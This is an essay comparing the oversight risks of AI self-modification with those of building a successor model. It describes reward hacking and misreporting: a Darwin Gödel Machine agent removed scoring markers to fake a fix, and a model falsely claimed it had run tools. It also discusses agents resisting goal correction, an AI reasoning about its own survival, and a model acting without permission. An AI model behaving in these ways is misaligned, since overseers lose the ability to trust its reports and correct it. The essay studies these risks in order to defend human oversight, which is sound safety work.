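A developer that builds a successor, M2, still has the original, M1. Staff can give both systems the same tasks, ask M1 to look for faults in M2, and go back to M1 if they find any. A program that overwrites itself leaves no earlier version to compare or restore unless somebody has saved a copy. Saving a copy is easy but may not be enough. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, points out that restoring a robot's old software does not repair an object it has damaged. Similarly, restoring M1 would not make a password secret again if the changed version had already sent it to someone.

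The two acts also differ in where the goals come from. A program that edits its tools can leave its goals unchanged, whereas a new network acquires its goals in training. Retraining M1's own weights falls in between. Training would start from M1's existing goals but could shift them, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that M1's hidden traits would pass more easily to the retrained model than to an unrelated network.

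Edits are usually much smaller steps than new models. That makes each one easier to check, but their effects compound. A system that became 1% better every day would be about 38 times better after a year (1.01³⁶⁵). Edits can also come very quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. A review board that met once a month would see only the accumulated result.

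Finally, outsiders can see a large training run more easily than an edit to a model's software, because the edit can run on the computers the model already uses. To find such an edit, an inspector would need access to the developer's records. Gong and colleagues recommend examining the whole series of changes and everything derived from them, as well as each accepted update, because some effects appear only in later versions.

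### A proof that the rewrite is worth making

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest standard for self-modification. A Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is a theoretical program that deals with the world while also searching for proofs about its own code. It may rewrite any part of that code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that

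expected utility of this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues to search, so the expected reward from leaving the code alone already accounts for better rewrites that it might find later. Suppose the expected total reward is 100 if the machine never changes, 110 if it makes a certain rewrite now, and 120 if it keeps searching. It should then keep searching. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

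Schmidhuber's machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove worthwhile because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. He also acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine could prove only that a statement is probably true. He argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite also covers the later rewrites it leads to. But if the machine must rely on proofs that its later versions have not yet found, it faces the Löbian obstacle.

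Proving that a change raises utility also doesn't prove that the change is safe. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, so it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. It could delete a safety check for the same reason if its designers had put the check in the code but not in the utility function.

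### Changes that pass a test

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system inspired by the Gödel machine but replaced the proof with tests. They began with a simple coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software that let it run commands and edit files. The agent studied records of its performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its software. The new version then took a coding test. The model's weights stayed the same, so the agent improved only its tools and working methods.

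The system archived every version that ran and could still edit code, not just the highest scorer. A separate program picked versions from the archive to modify themselves, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A weak version could therefore lead to a strong one. Two versions in the best agent's line of descent scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot test, which uses several programming languages. The improved software also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not been developed with. That model scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original software and 59.5% with the best version. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues used the same agent to make every change, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that improvements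 to the agent helped it make further improvements.

A side experiment shows how this standard can fail. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a program when it had not. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their scoring program detected the fault by looking for special markers. The agent's software recorded these markers whenever it used a tool, and the model copied them when it falsely claimed to have used one. One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 without fixing the fault, by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Another version made real progress on the fault and scored 1.67, so a rule that chose by score alone would have selected the version that removed the markers.

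Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They also ran the agents on isolated computers with time limits, and the archive let people trace each change and restore an earlier version. No agent could alter the program that managed the archive and picked the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The more of that procedure a system can change, the less people can learn from its test results, because it may have changed what counts as success.

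### When an agent protects its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues show that whether a system does this depends on how it evaluates its future.

One thought experiment involves an agent that earns 1 for each chess game it wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. It wins 60% of its games now, but would win only 10% with the new goal.

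| How the agent values the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | It changes its goal |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as well as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | It is indifferent and may change by accident |
| By its present goal, expecting its play to get worse | 0.6 | 0.1 | It keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues use the term "realistic" for the agent that keeps its goal. They prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its goal, any new policy it adopts will choose actions that are equally good by that goal. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

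The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but M1 would not know this about a more capable version of itself. The proof also leaves open other ways to cheat. A realistic agent might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

A realistic agent protects whatever goal it started with, which is the more serious drawback for people who want to stay in charge. If its designers tried to correct a mistake in the goal, the agent would resist. If they meant the goal to develop as the agent learned what people value, the agent might modify itself to stop learning. M1's developer therefore needs a system that will not change its own goals but will let people change them, and the theorem does not show how to build one.

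### Keeping the total risk finite

A system that modifies itself may make thousands of changes, so even a small error rate matters. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a "safety gate" that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts proposal *n* if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

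- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The condition on δ limits the total risk. The condition on TPR rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting almost everything.

A constant error rate is not good enough. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent. If the gate wrongly accepts 1% of proposals, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the steps continue. If the error rate at step *n* is instead 0.01/*n*², the rates over infinitely many steps add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0164, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe proposal stays under 1.7%. But by step 100, the gate must accept no more than one unsafe proposal in a million.

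A gate that relies on imperfect signs can become this strict only by also rejecting safe changes. In one of Scrivens's examples, the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts about 9% of safe ones. If it can accept only one unsafe change in a million, it accepts about 0.009% of safe ones. A gate that followed the 0.01/*n*² rule would accept fewer than one safe change in total, on average, however long it ran.

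Scrivens proves that gates of this kind cannot meet both conditions when the error rate falls in this way, and proposes a different kind of gate called a verifier. The verifier starts from a version known to be safe by some margin *m* and uses a limit *L* on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in its weights. Any version closer than *m*/*L* to the starting point must then be safe. With a margin of 10 and a limit of 2, for example, the verifier would accept every version within a distance of 5.

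The contrast between the two kinds of gate is less fundamental than Scrivens suggests. "Accept anything within a distance of 5" is also a yes-or-no rule. It avoids the impossibility result because it uses information that marks out a region containing only safe changes, and the result applies only to gates without such information. A test that reliably separated safe changes from unsafe ones would avoid the result too. The mathematics shows that an error-prone test cannot be made good enough just by adjusting the pass mark.

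The verifier also works only for narrow definitions of safety and small changes. In an experiment with the old language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 versions tested inside the accepted distance passed, but the limit *L* was estimated from samples, not proven. For a network the size of Qwen-7B, the proven limit allows only about two training steps. A verifier could accept tiny changes forever without the system becoming much more capable, because the condition on TPR depends on how many changes are accepted, not on how much they improve the system. M2 would be far outside the accepted distance.

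Scrivens's condition on risk treats every wrong acceptance as permanent. If staff usually found and reversed bad changes before they did harm, a constant error rate might be tolerable. The 63% also depends on every proposal being unsafe. If only one in ten were, it would fall to about 9.5%. A finite total does not guarantee safety, although Scrivens at one point calls such a system "almost surely safe". With the 0.01/*n*² rule, the gate still has about a 1.6% chance of letting something unsafe through.

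The most important difference between building a successor and modifying oneself is the number of steps. A developer that built five successors, with a 1% chance each time of approving an unsafe one, would have about a 4.9% chance of approving at least one unsafe successor, so it would not need an error rate that kept shrinking towards zero. Scrivens accepts that a fallible test may be adequate for perhaps 100 steps or fewer. A system that edits itself many times a day would pass 100 steps within weeks.

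### When the creator is an AI

If M1 built M2 for its own purposes, it would face the same problem with M2 that people face with M1. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that a capable, goal-seeking AI may therefore have good reason not to improve itself. The improved version might have different goals, and would then threaten the original's plans.

Some readers replied that modifying oneself is different because the result is still the same system. Salib answers that the risk is the same either way. If the new version does not share the old one's goals, it will have reason to keep its own rather than change back. The original might predict such a shift just before it happened and stop, but Salib doubts it could do so without closely monitoring the relevant parts of its own network.

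Whether the argument works depends on M1's chance of achieving its goal alone and on how likely M2 is to share that goal. Suppose M1 has a 40% chance alone, a 90% chance with the help of an M2 that shares the goal, and no chance if it builds one that does not. M1 should then build M2 only if it is more than 44% sure that M2 will share the goal (0.4/0.9). If M1 expects its developer to replace it soon, its chance alone might be only 10%, which would lower the threshold to 11% (0.1/0.9).

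If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues instead that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. It adds that they may not do so in ways people would like. Some improvements also carry little of the risk that worries Salib. M1 could run on more chips, or prove that a faster program gives the same answers as a slower one, without necessarily changing its goals. Even if most AIs held back, the first to improve itself might not care about keeping its goals.

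Salib's argument is therefore a weak reason to do without human approval. The reluctance it describes also protects people only while M1 cannot align M2. Once M1 could reliably give M2 the same goals as M1, it would have no reason to hold back, even if those goals were bad for everyone else.

### What developers tell their models

A model is more likely to work on its successor because its developer asked it to than because it decided to on its own. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should not influence the training or values of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people it answers to have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When it helps develop a model, it should follow their intentions and not try to preserve its own traits. It may decline the work but should not secretly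 sabotage it. It should not be especially lenient when evaluating its successors.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is more general in its late-2025 versions. A model should pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. It must not treat self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or acquiring computing power as ends in themselves. This would forbid M1 from shaping M2 for the sake of M1's own survival, although the rule doesn't specifically address training other models.

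Under these rules, an AI should be willing to let people change its goals, unlike Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. The rules also remove the motive Salib relies on, because an M1 that does not mind whether its traits survive has no selfish reason to fear an M2 with different goals. Any caution M1 shows therefore has to come from concern for what people want. Both documents describe intended behaviour, which training may fail to produce. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

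### Which act needs the stricter standard

The standards for self-modification leave people with much less to do than the standards for building a successor.

| Standard | Evidence | Judge | Reversibility | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Proof that a rewrite raises expected utility | The machine's own proof checker | Only through another rewrite that it proves useful | None after the start |
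| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on coding tests | A fixed program that the agent cannot edit | Earlier versions stay in an archive | None for each change, though people monitor the system |
| Scrivens's verifier | Distance from a version known to be safe | A fixed gate | Not part of the method | None for each change |
| Staged safety case for a successor | An argument supported by tests and monitoring | The developer's staff | M1 remains, but harm M2 has done may last | At each stage |
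| Outside approval of a successor | Risk assessments and licensed tests | A government agency | As for a safety case, with a wait before M2 builds M3 | Before training and internal use |

This difference is reasonable because people can review one new model over several weeks but can't review hundreds of edits a day. A developer could sensibly approve a class of edits in advance, such as changes to M1's tools, as long as M1's weights stayed fixed, staff kept a working copy of the old version, and M1 could not alter the program that accepted the changes. Building M2 should require much more evidence because M2 would be a large step and its goals would be newly trained.

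That order should be reversed when a self-modification removes the means of correcting it. If M1 overwrites the only copy of itself, staff cannot restore the earlier version. If it changes its goals, the new version may resist attempts to restore the old ones. The most dangerous edit is to the program that tests and accepts M1's changes, because every later test result would depend on it. Each of these edits should require separate staff approval, based on evidence from a judge that M1 cannot influence, even if the edit is only a few lines long.

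A developer should also assess the combined effect of small changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without changing any weights, so a rule that applied only to training runs would not have covered any of that improvement. If M1's edits to itself make it as capable as the planned M2, it should go through the same approval as M2 would, even if it is still called M1. The red line on human approval already covers an AI that improves itself as well as one that improves another.
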